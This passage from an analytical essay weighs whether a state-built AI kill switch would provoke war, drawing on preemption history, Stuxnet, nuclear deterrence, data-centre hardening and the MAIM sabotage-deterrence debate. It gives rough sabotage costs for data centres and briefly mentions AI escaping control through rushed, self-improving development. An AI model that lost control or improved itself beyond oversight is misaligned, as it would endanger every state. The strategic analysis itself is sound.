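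Progress in AI itself is just as hard to date, as Arnold argued. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the newsletter *Geopolitics of AGI*, warns that rivals might therefore watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### How rarely states preempt

Dan Reiter, an American political scientist, found that fear of attack had rarely caused wars. His paper *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) identified only three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. He argued that even those three had other motives.

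Reiter's explanation is that attacking first harms a state politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. She refused to strike first, partly because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. German leaders made a similar calculation in 1914. According to Levy, who follows the historian Fritz Fischer, they wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

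*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a broader count by the political scientist Dan Lindley, gives a higher figure. It classes between 19% and 33% of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars as preemptive or preventive, depending on the definitions. The best estimate is 29%, or about 23 wars. The share rises over time, from at most 18% before 1900 to at least 30% after 1945.

Reiter and Lindley counted different things, since Reiter left out purely preventive wars. If both are roughly right, states have gone to war much more often because they expected to grow weaker than because they expected an attack within days. Critics of the kill switch would then have a stronger argument in the commitment problem than in Schelling's burglar. But the AI race gives states a motive for preventive war even without a switch.

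Neither study can show how dangerous a new first-strike advantage would be. Such advantages may have been rare, and if so, the small number of preemptive wars doesn't indicate how many there would be if these advantages became more common. Lists of wars also tend to leave out single air raids, which are the closest historical match for an attack on a data centre.

### Raids on nuclear programmes

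Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, as well as attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. Most of the actual attacks came during wars already under way. Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked Germany's heavy water supply in Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was the notable exception.

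Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack a state's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, when they had already fought that state, when the two had very different foreign policies, and when that state was highly autocratic. Attackers sometimes accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. China and the United States fit part of this description, since they fought each other in Korea and disagree about Taiwan. But many governments that considered an attack never ordered one.

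The United States twice chose not to attack a rival before it acquired nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s, it did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, reports that proposals for preventive war "never got a serious hearing", and considers a moral aversion to starting wars the most important reason. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, Lyndon Johnson's advisers discussed attacking China's nuclear sites. They decided against an unprovoked attack, although they knew what the sites were for, roughly when the test would come, and that China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

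Iran's experience is less reassuring. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior officers. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel, and then at an American air base in Qatar after giving notice. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, in the war in which Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attacks in either year.

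The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to America and Israel, was wrecking Iranian centrifuges about fifteen years before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, so sabotage did not permanently replace force. Stuxnet was in effect a disabling capability aimed at a nuclear programme instead of an AI programme, and Iran's reaction is the closest thing to a test of how a target behaves. Iran did not start a war to destroy the units that had made the worm. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with flooding the websites of American financial companies between 2011 and 2013, but those attacks, though irritating and expensive, were nowhere near a first strike.

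Iran was much weaker than the states that sabotaged it, and China would have more options. Still, the record offers less evidence about targets attacking a kill switch's builder than about strong states attacking a weaker rival's project. The AI equivalent is an American strike on Chinese data centres, which CNAS has already raised for discussion. A kill switch programme might add to that risk by producing better target lists or by persuading officials that a strike is feasible.

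### What nuclear retaliation changes

China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities. In the two illustrative models, this raises the harm from war, possibly far above the 60 at which the target preferred to wait. It may also shrink the loss of power that makes a target want to fight now.

Fearon addresses the second point in a chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a state that size would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Fearon concludes that even huge economic growth from AGI would not let its owner conquer or easily coerce a nuclear state. If he is right, a target whose AI is switched off loses money and influence but keeps its territory and government.

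In the prevention model, the target's odds might then fall from 50% to 45% rather than to 20%. A target that expected a share of 45 later would have no reason to fight for 40 now.

Fearon does not think nuclear weapons rule out war. He thinks they turn a serious conflict from a contest of strength into an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A Chinese government that thought its AI programme was essential to its survival might accept a very high risk to protect it, while an American government that wanted insurance against a distant danger might not.

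The reassurance would no longer hold if a target believed that AI could disarm it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon doubts that AGI could give anyone the confidence to try. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at once, which would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could also add decoys and cut its weapons off from outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise judges that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence before rivals noticed and intervened.

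These arguments are about whether a disarming strike would succeed, but a frightened target might think one would succeed even if it would not. Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis, which is Schelling's problem. A switch that can reach only data centres should add little to that fear, but one that could plausibly reach military networks as well would add much more. A target that found the code might not be able to tell which kind of switch it had found.

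Hacking may also make attackers hesitate. Fearon points out that a commander who suspects hidden enemy code in his systems cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work. If both sides have this worry, it becomes what he calls "a mild force for peace". Hacking would instead make war more likely if one side could clean its own networks while disabling the other's.

Nuclear weapons are least useful against small attacks. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but in May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including air bases, and Pakistan fired back. The fighting stopped after four days. Mueller expects American and Chinese nuclear forces to discourage large strikes on AI infrastructure. But he is certain that some attacks would be subtle, limited or ambiguous enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, and neither side can know in advance which attacks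 those are.

### Preventive attack in a race for AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of prevention to AI. They work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think preventive war is more likely when a state has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it than when a state wants to stop a rival from gaining one.

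The state leading in AI is a more likely attacker than the frightened state behind it. If the United States reached AGI first and also had a switch, the greater danger might be that it would use the switch to keep China from catching up. Halting a training run would look much less drastic than a war, and officials might see it as a way to avoid one.

Burdette and Demelash wrote about AGI in general, not about kill switches. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their paper, lists four variables that determine the pressure to attack. Clark (2025) quotes them in full in *Import AI 430*, and they can help separate the pressure a kill switch would add from the pressure the AI race already creates.

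- **The expected shift in power.** The race for AGI threatens a large shift by itself. A switch adds to it if the target believes that the builder could halt its progress at will.
- **How well an attack would work.** A target that attacked the switch would face hidden copies and dispersed operators, so this variable argues for restraint. It argues for attack on the builder's side, where officials may trust a tool they have never tested.
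- **What an attack would cost.** War between nuclear powers would be ruinous. Sabotage looks cheap, and a switch would make it look cheaper.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** An implant in an AI developer's network is evidence of hostile intent. A government that had been unsure about its rival might stop being unsure.

China and the United States already know that AI could shift power between them and that a war would be terrible. A kill switch would probably make its largest difference if the target discovered it and concluded that the builder expects their rivalry to end in war. Years of mutual espionage have not led either government to that conclusion, however, and discovering a single implant might not do so either.

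Clark points to the role of leaders' beliefs. The RAND paper says an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology, spreading slowly through the economy, would expect to have time to catch up. Advocates of a kill switch usually stress how decisive AGI will be. If they convince Beijing as well as Washington, they increase the pressure on both to attack, even if nobody builds the switch.

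Mueller, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, also thinks beliefs matter more than the technology. He argues that the AI race would cause more wars only if leaders became more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. Most discussion concentrates on the first condition. On deterrence, he notes that states often dislike one another but seldom fight. He sees no clear reason why it should work less well for disputes about AI unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world far more dangerous.

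China may not want to attack American AI at all. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they had learned, and try to put it to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research that Chinese spies were collecting. A kill switch would upset this plan if it could stop China from using what it had copied.

Mueller is more worried about covert action. A ground invasion takes so many resources that a poor chance of success is usually enough to deter it. Some attacks on AI would take so few that a state might try them even with tiny odds of success. If the state also expects nobody to trace the attack, a threat to retaliate will not stop it. He advises governments to resist "clandestine preventive gambits" against a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation. His warning applies equally to a state building a kill switch and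 to a target that sabotages the builder's laboratory.

The contributors disagree about how the speed of the AI race affects its danger. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI during which nobody knows what rivals can do, and suggests a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks racing is itself the danger, because it leads developers to cut corners. A secret switch programme seems harmful on either view, because it adds another capability for rivals to guess at and gives the target a reason to hurry, including by deploying systems before they are ready.

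Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They do not propose limiting the pace of progress. In terms of the prevention model, resilience would reduce what an attacker could gain and leave the defender's odds closer to where they started.

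### What the law would allow

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the other state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may use force shortly before an attack lands. The traditional standard dates from the 1840s, when the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote, after British forces had destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

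Mueller notes that preemptive war, which answers an imminent attack, may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Few strikes in response to a kill switch would count as preemptive. If China had solid evidence that American missiles were about to hit its data centres, it could claim a right to strike the launchers. It would have a much weaker claim to strike a laboratory in Maryland where engineers were still writing code. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Israel suffered little for it.

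An implant is a harder case, because the attack it prepares might not count as force. In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI, mainly by corrupting the data that Chinese developers use for training. They think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not invoke self-defence. But they think most cyber sabotage falls below the threshold of force and would not need that justification. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, which destroyed machinery, as a use of force, though no state has said so.

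If Corn and Jensen are right, China would probably have no right to respond with missiles to code that paused a Chinese training run for a week, but it might if the code ruined the cooling system and burned out the chips. Sabotage below that threshold could still break international law if it coerced China in matters that are its own to decide. China could then take countermeasures, meaning acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disrupting the servers that controlled the code.

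The law therefore makes an open first strike more politically damaging, and Reiter thought the political damage was already enough to deter most such strikes. The law does much less to discourage quiet sabotage by either side.

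## Hardening, hiding and building a switch in return

A state that fears a switch but will not fight over it can still protect its AI, move it, hide it, or prepare to damage the builder's AI. Critics expect an arms race to follow, because the builder will try to improve its switch as it becomes less useful. Whether that happens depends partly on which side can keep up more cheaply.

### Nitze's test

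In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Ronald Reagan, said that expanding an American missile shield should cost less than adding enough missiles to overwhelm it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could restore its position by buying more missiles, and both sides would go on spending. His test counts only the cost of these additions, not what each side has already spent.

For a kill switch, let *a* be what the builder pays to add one more way of stopping a data centre, and *d* what the target pays to block it. The target passes Nitze's test if

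*d* < *a*.

A builder that keeps improving its switch then spends more than the target does and gains nothing, so it has a reason to stop.

Defending a data centre can look hopeless because, by some estimates, disabling one would cost so little. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit to an American AI data centre with former special forces operators. Its authors are brothers who run Gladstone AI, the firm that called for "denial capabilities". One operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers put the cost of an attack at $20,000 to $30,000 and the value of the facility at $2 billion, more than 66,000 times as much.

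But that ratio compares the cost of the attack with the value of the facility, not with the cost of defending it. The attack would also do much less than $2 billion of damage. If the facility has a useful life of five years, losing six months of it costs about $200 million. The brothers also say that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If a $10,000 addition forces the saboteur to use a $200,000 method, the defender comes out well ahead. The public version leaves out the methods, so nobody can use it to estimate what the next round of attack and defence would cost.

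The defender's main difficulty is the number of places to guard. Suppose a site has 40 weak points and each costs $25,000 to protect. Full protection costs $1 million, while a saboteur with $30,000 needs only one point that the guards missed. Karl Mueller makes the general point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a defence with gaps may be worth little, because an attacker can choose to attack the gaps. On these invented figures, the defence fails Nitze's test badly. The site's owner could still afford it, since $1 million is 0.05% of what the site cost, and failing the test matters only when the sums become large enough to strain the owner's budget.

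The $20,000 is also only the price of the equipment. It leaves out most of what a government might spend, including the cost of getting trained people to the building and of a war if China or the United States works out who sent them. Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible and want defences good enough to identify who was behind an attack, so that a threat to retaliate is believable. Their cost estimate rests on the judgement of two people at one site. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that they had heard of an attack on a component of a similar data centre, which would have closed the centre for months if it had succeeded.

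Implants may have the opposite economics. Intruders can spend years placing code that an engineer can delete in an afternoon, so *d* is tiny once somebody has found the code, and the defender spends most of its money looking for it.

### Burying and dispersing

Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, beyond the reach of Israel's bombs. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on the site, of a type that only the United States has. The mountain had protected Fordow from every likely attacker except the United States. Burying a Chinese AI laboratory would do little to protect it, because the United States is its most likely attacker.

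Data centres are also harder to bury than centrifuges. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so transformers and cooling plant have to stay at or near the surface. An attacker can hit that equipment without having to penetrate the rock, and burial doesn't protect against an implant.

Excavation takes years and satellites can watch it, so an adversary has time to attack before it is finished. In 2011 and 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Fordow would soon put Iran in a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack, and used this to argue for acting earlier. Israel did not attack then, but a state building a kill switch has the same motive to attack when it sees a rival digging, because its switch (or its missiles) will be less useful once the tunnels are finished. Burial therefore makes later crises less dangerous but increases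 the danger during construction.

Dispersal has fewer drawbacks. Suppose a Chinese developer needs four units of computing power at $500 million each. If all four are in one building, a single successful attack stops the work. If each is on a separate site and the developer adds a fifth as a spare, an attacker must stop two sites to slow the work. But the spare costs $500 million and a second raid might cost only thousands of dollars, so dispersal fails Nitze's test by even more than guarding did.

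Dispersal does much better against an attacker who needs to stay hidden. If each raid has an 80% chance of going untraced, the chance that five all do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each raid works 70% of the time, the chance that all five work is about 17%. These figures assume the raids are independent, so they wouldn't hold if every site shared a flaw. Even so, dispersal pushes the builder of a kill switch away from quiet sabotage and towards an open campaign, which the threat of retaliation deters more reliably.

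Spreading chips across sites costs the developer money and slows training, because data has to travel farther between them. But a spare site threatens nobody, and the switch's builder can see it by satellite without having to guess its purpose.

### Moving abroad or in among civilians

A target might also put its data centres where an attack would be politically awkward. Chinese companies already rent computing power in South-East Asia, and an American missile strike on a training cluster in Malaysia would be an attack on Malaysia. The 2026 war with Iran showed how much protection a data centre gets from being on foreign soil.

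On 1 March, in response to the American campaign Operation Epic Fury, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and said that fire suppression systems had caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Customers in the region lost service. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, instead attribute the damage there to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

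About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the Gulf, along with arms makers such as Boeing. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran carried out neither threat, but they still conclude that cheap long-range drones can endanger very expensive buildings.

Iran was fighting a war with the United States, and American companies had valuable property within range. It was not trying to win an AI race or respond to a kill switch. Every operator of a large data centre now has reason to consider the threat of drone attacks, whether or not any government builds a kill switch. Critics therefore cannot count all later hardening of data centres as harm caused by trying to build one.

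Brookings asks which assets and workloads can safely go to which countries, and under what conditions, but does not rule out putting frontier data centres abroad. A developer has less need to be near its customers when training a model than when answering their queries. Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are available but costly, and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A host government can also compel a company to hand over data or change its operations, and gains leverage in later disputes because the owner cannot easily move the building. Washington might then have to promise to defend the host.

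A Chinese developer operating abroad would face the same problems, and its host might also give in to American pressure. Being abroad would make an open strike less likely in a crisis, but any strike that did happen would draw in a third state. Being abroad would not protect the developer's systems from an implant.

Placing training runs among civilians at home works in a similar way. Mueller notes that putting potential targets near a population makes an attack on them look more likely to cause escalation, which makes a threat of retaliation more credible. However, Clancy and Naugle point out that older data centres may lack the electrical capacity and liquid cooling that current AI needs, so a developer cannot simply move a large training run into an ordinary office park. A developer could build a new cluster on a city's grid, but this would discourage attacks by making them deadlier, which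 is dangerous because an attacker who switched off the substation might also cut power to hospitals.

### Hiding the work and replacing suspect parts

Concealment can be easy when a developer only has to keep quiet about what it is running. Hiding a data centre is harder, because its power lines and cooling plant reveal it. A target could leave its data centres in plain sight and disguise the training run inside as routine work for a cloud service.

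This response does the most to confuse the builder. In the earlier example of false alarms, American intelligence was right about one alarm in four. Suppose that Chinese concealment halves its detection rate to 40% and, by making ordinary work look suspicious, doubles the false alarms to 10%. The probability that an alarm is correct falls to

0.02 × 0.4 / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.08.

About twelve in thirteen alarms would then be false. A cautious builder would learn to distrust its intelligence and hold back. A frightened one might act on weaker signs, because it could no longer expect a clear warning. The target cannot choose which kind of builder it faces, so hiding could either protect it or endanger it.

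Replacing foreign parts is slower but less destabilising. China's move away from Nvidia is the familiar example, and Harris and Harris show that Americans have the same worry about Chinese equipment. They say that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also point to baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these chips, and they expect that Chinese intelligence is already interested in it.

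Moving such supply chains home would take years, and a former intelligence official said that only control of every step, from the mine to the installed part, would guarantee safety. The target spends more money and often gets worse equipment, but it permanently and publicly removes one kind of switch without gaining any means of attack. This should make the next crisis a little less dangerous, although two countries that no longer buy each other's machines also have less to lose from a quarrel.

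### What Iran did after Stuxnet

Building a switch in return may be the cheapest response for a state that already has good hackers, and it is nearly invisible. It is also among the most dangerous, because both sides then have implants they may feel pressure to use before someone deletes them. Iran is the best test of whether targets respond this way.

An early version of Stuxnet closed valves at the Natanz enrichment plant to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and showed operators recordings of normal readings. Later versions changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and outside analysts generally think the worm caused much of the damage. The setback was short, as output of low-enriched uranium grew during 2010, and by late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges at Natanz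 and Fordow.

Iran built Fordow as a hedge against bombing, not as a reply to Stuxnet. It had begun work on the site by 2007, well before anyone had publicly identified the worm, and Iranian officials told international inspectors that they wanted a site that could survive military attack.

There is better evidence that Iran's cyber attacks were a reply. Iran created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. That August, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, an attack that American officials attribute to Iran. Attacks that flooded American banks' websites with traffic were already under way. A National Security Agency document from April 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden, says intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector.

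This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but "Western activities" covers more than Stuxnet. In those years the United States and Europe were cutting off Iran's oil sales and its access to banks, and assassins were killing its nuclear scientists. Shamoon also seems to have had a closer model than Stuxnet. According to the same document, Iran had learned from an April 2012 attack that wiped computers in its own oil industry. Iranian hacking did not begin with Stuxnet either. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army defaced Twitter in December 2009, and after that year's protests the government had domestic reasons to invest in such skills.

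Stuxnet probably made Iran build its cyber forces faster and aim them more at the West, but it is unlikely to be the reason Iran built them. The weapons Iran used were nothing like Stuxnet. They wiped office computers and blocked websites at companies that had nothing to do with the worm. Retaliation may therefore hit whoever is easiest to reach, which is worrying for bystanders but gives the original builder little reason to fear for its own programme.

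Later sabotage at Natanz is easier to connect to what Iran did next. After an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall in July 2020, Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. In April 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel cut the plant's power. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level until then, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the step as an answer to the sabotage. Iran was negotiating over its nuclear programme in Vienna at the time, so it also wanted leverage.

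There is clearer evidence that Iran dug deeper and sped up its work than that it struck back at the saboteurs' own projects. China would need less time to respond in kind, because groups such as Volt Typhoon already have access to American infrastructure, and its leaders might only have to give them different targets. That access makes such a response more likely, but it also means that an American switch would add less to the existing danger.

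### Hurrying, and the case for riding it out

A target can also try to finish developing its AI before the switch is ready. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats of attack may give states a reason to hurry, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to prevent the strike. Hurrying costs little money at first, but it means less testing and a greater chance of an accident, which could also harm other states. Outsiders can hardly tell it apart from ordinary competition. It is the worst response for the next crisis, because the switch's builder would have less time to judge what was happening and the target might be running a system it did not understand.

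The strongest reply to the critics is that hardening makes this hurry unnecessary. Suppose a target that works carefully faces a 50% chance of an attack that would do 100 units of damage. By rushing it could escape the attack, but it would add a 5% chance of an accident that would do 400. Its expected loss is then 20 if it rushes and 50 if it works carefully, so it rushes. If spare sites and better protection cut the damage from an attack to 30, the expected loss from working carefully falls to 15, and that becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, and the argument requires only that the target fear the switch more than the race itself, because a state that is hurrying to beat its rival will keep hurrying even if its sites are better protected.

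The nuclear precedent is encouraging. In the 1950s RAND analysts warned that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases. The United States later protected its bombers better and put missiles in silos and submarines, so a president could wait until after an attack to decide how to respond. Mazarr thinks the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could disarm the other, and he wants similar protection for AI. He would hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI industry, add spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

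Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* turns this idea into a strategy. They think the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want a resilient AI industry, so that an attack would neither look attractive nor halt American progress. They also want countermeasures, so that a new Chinese weapon would not force Washington to choose between surrender and war. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open whichever state is ahead.

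Mueller's earlier chapter describes the kinds of protection available. Active defences intercept an attack, while concealment and deception misdirect it. Hardening differs by target, since protecting a building from a missile has little in common with protecting software from a hacker or an employee from bribery. Redundancy, including spare capacity in allied countries, lets work resume after a loss. According to an unsigned blog review of the Rideout paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the paper also proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a national intelligence centre for AI.

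The review questions whether all this would be "relatively low-cost", a description it attributes to the paper. Duplicated sites waste computing power, and engineers who work on security are not improving models. Mueller himself says that a state bears most of the burden of protection in advance, and that the more valuable it thinks an early lead is, the more it will resent the delay. In the United States, private companies own the buildings and can resist. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because their owners cannot refit them to the necessary standard.

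A harder problem is Mueller's earlier point that some attacks are so easy to attempt that a low chance of success does not deter states from trying them. A state may keep sending phishing emails to even the best-defended data centre in the world. Resilience limits the damage but does not stop the attempts, so the target may face constant sabotage even if no single attack is worth a war.

The review also objects that Beijing might read American hardening as preparation to break away from its rivals. Mueller is less worried, because spare transformers and better locks give a state almost no power to attack. Both could be right about different policies. If the United States hardened its data centres and built no switch, Chinese planners would see a rival that was harder to hurt but no more able to hurt them. Harris and Harris instead want a secure national project that would from the start be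 part of an offensive effort to disrupt similar projects abroad. Chinese planners who knew that would have good reason to see the hardening as cover for an attack and to speed up their own AI work.

Protection might also be useless if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a follower could never catch up. In that case, the review argues, surviving the transition would only postpone defeat. Supporters of MAIM similarly object that a leader with invulnerable data centres leaves its rivals with no way to slow it down. But a state that has fallen behind does not have to protect its AI to stay secure. It could harden its nuclear forces against cyber attack, or steal the leader's models, as Wildeford suggests in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If nuclear weapons protect China as well as Fearon expects, China would have much less reason to hurry than a state whose security depended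 entirely on a few data centres.

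## Whether the threat of sabotage could keep the peace

Hardening and dispersal make an AI project difficult to stop, but some strategists think the world would be safer if such projects stayed easy to stop, because no government would then dare to race for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, made this case and named the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

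The argument that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace starts from the danger one state's superintelligence would pose to other states. The state that built it could use it to dominate the others, and if that state lost control, the system itself would threaten them. Either way, the other states would have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. Every government can foresee this, so none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

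States would escalate the sabotage in stages, beginning with espionage and covert interference, such as spoiling a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the last stage could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether the milder methods work.

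Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose conditions intended to keep sabotage from leading to war. Governments should explain the escalation ladder to one another beforehand, so nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a wider offensive. They should put AI data centres far from cities, so a strike on one would kill fewer people. They should also let rivals see enough of the work inside to tell ordinary development from a bid for dominance.

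A kill switch is the kind of tool this threat requires, so MAIM is the best argument for crediting one with keeping the peace.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat that a government that destroys its enemy's cities will lose its own, even though the retaliation saves nobody. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM instead relies on the threat of making the forbidden project fail, which they call deterrence by denial. Arming a neighbour so that an invasion would fail is also denial, while promising economic sanctions after an invasion is punishment.

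Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM would reverse the logic of the Cold War by making readiness to strike first the norm.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject several objections from Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear knowledge of who had attacked and weapons that would survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it, and that the saboteur does not need to survive an attack to act.

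This answers the objection about attribution only in part. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which is hard to do anonymously. If a cooling system fails in Texas and nobody admits responsibility, American officials may not know which activity provoked the attack, or even that it was an attack. Admitting responsibility would make the warning clear but invite retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to take that seriously, so retaliation still matters even though the scheme does not depend on it.

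The comparison with Iran also poses a problem for MAIM's defenders. Sabotage and threats did not persuade Iran to abandon enrichment, and its enemies eventually bombed it. China and the United States would have to escalate in the same way against a nuclear-armed opponent.

### Would the race be dangerous without sabotage?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by first arguing that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than its rivals could answer them, and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. They expect superintelligence to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Poor information about rivals and sudden breakthroughs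 would then push states towards hasty attacks, whether or not anybody had proposed MAIM. Critics such as Arnold object that rivals cannot observe each other's progress, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is a problem for the whole race, not only for MAIM.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways the race could lead to war without any sabotage programme. The race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each go into a war expecting to win. A crisis over Taiwan would be more likely to end in war. The race could also end with nobody in control of the AI,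 because developers in a hurry neglect safety.

These dangers would exist even if nobody attempted to build a kill switch, so they belong in *H*₀, the expected harm in that case. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. The researchers think leaders might take that risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

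Other critics doubt that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney think that progress may be gradual, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that well-protected nuclear forces would still deter attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a product. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, argues that a state could dominate a nuclear power only if it first cut the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level, which would take several difficult technical advances. It still warns that rivals may be tempted to start a preventive conflict.

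A defender of MAIM answered part of this in the comments beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, arguing that the gap in capability is what matters, and that a short gap in time can become a large gap in capability if research speeds up. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the usual pace.

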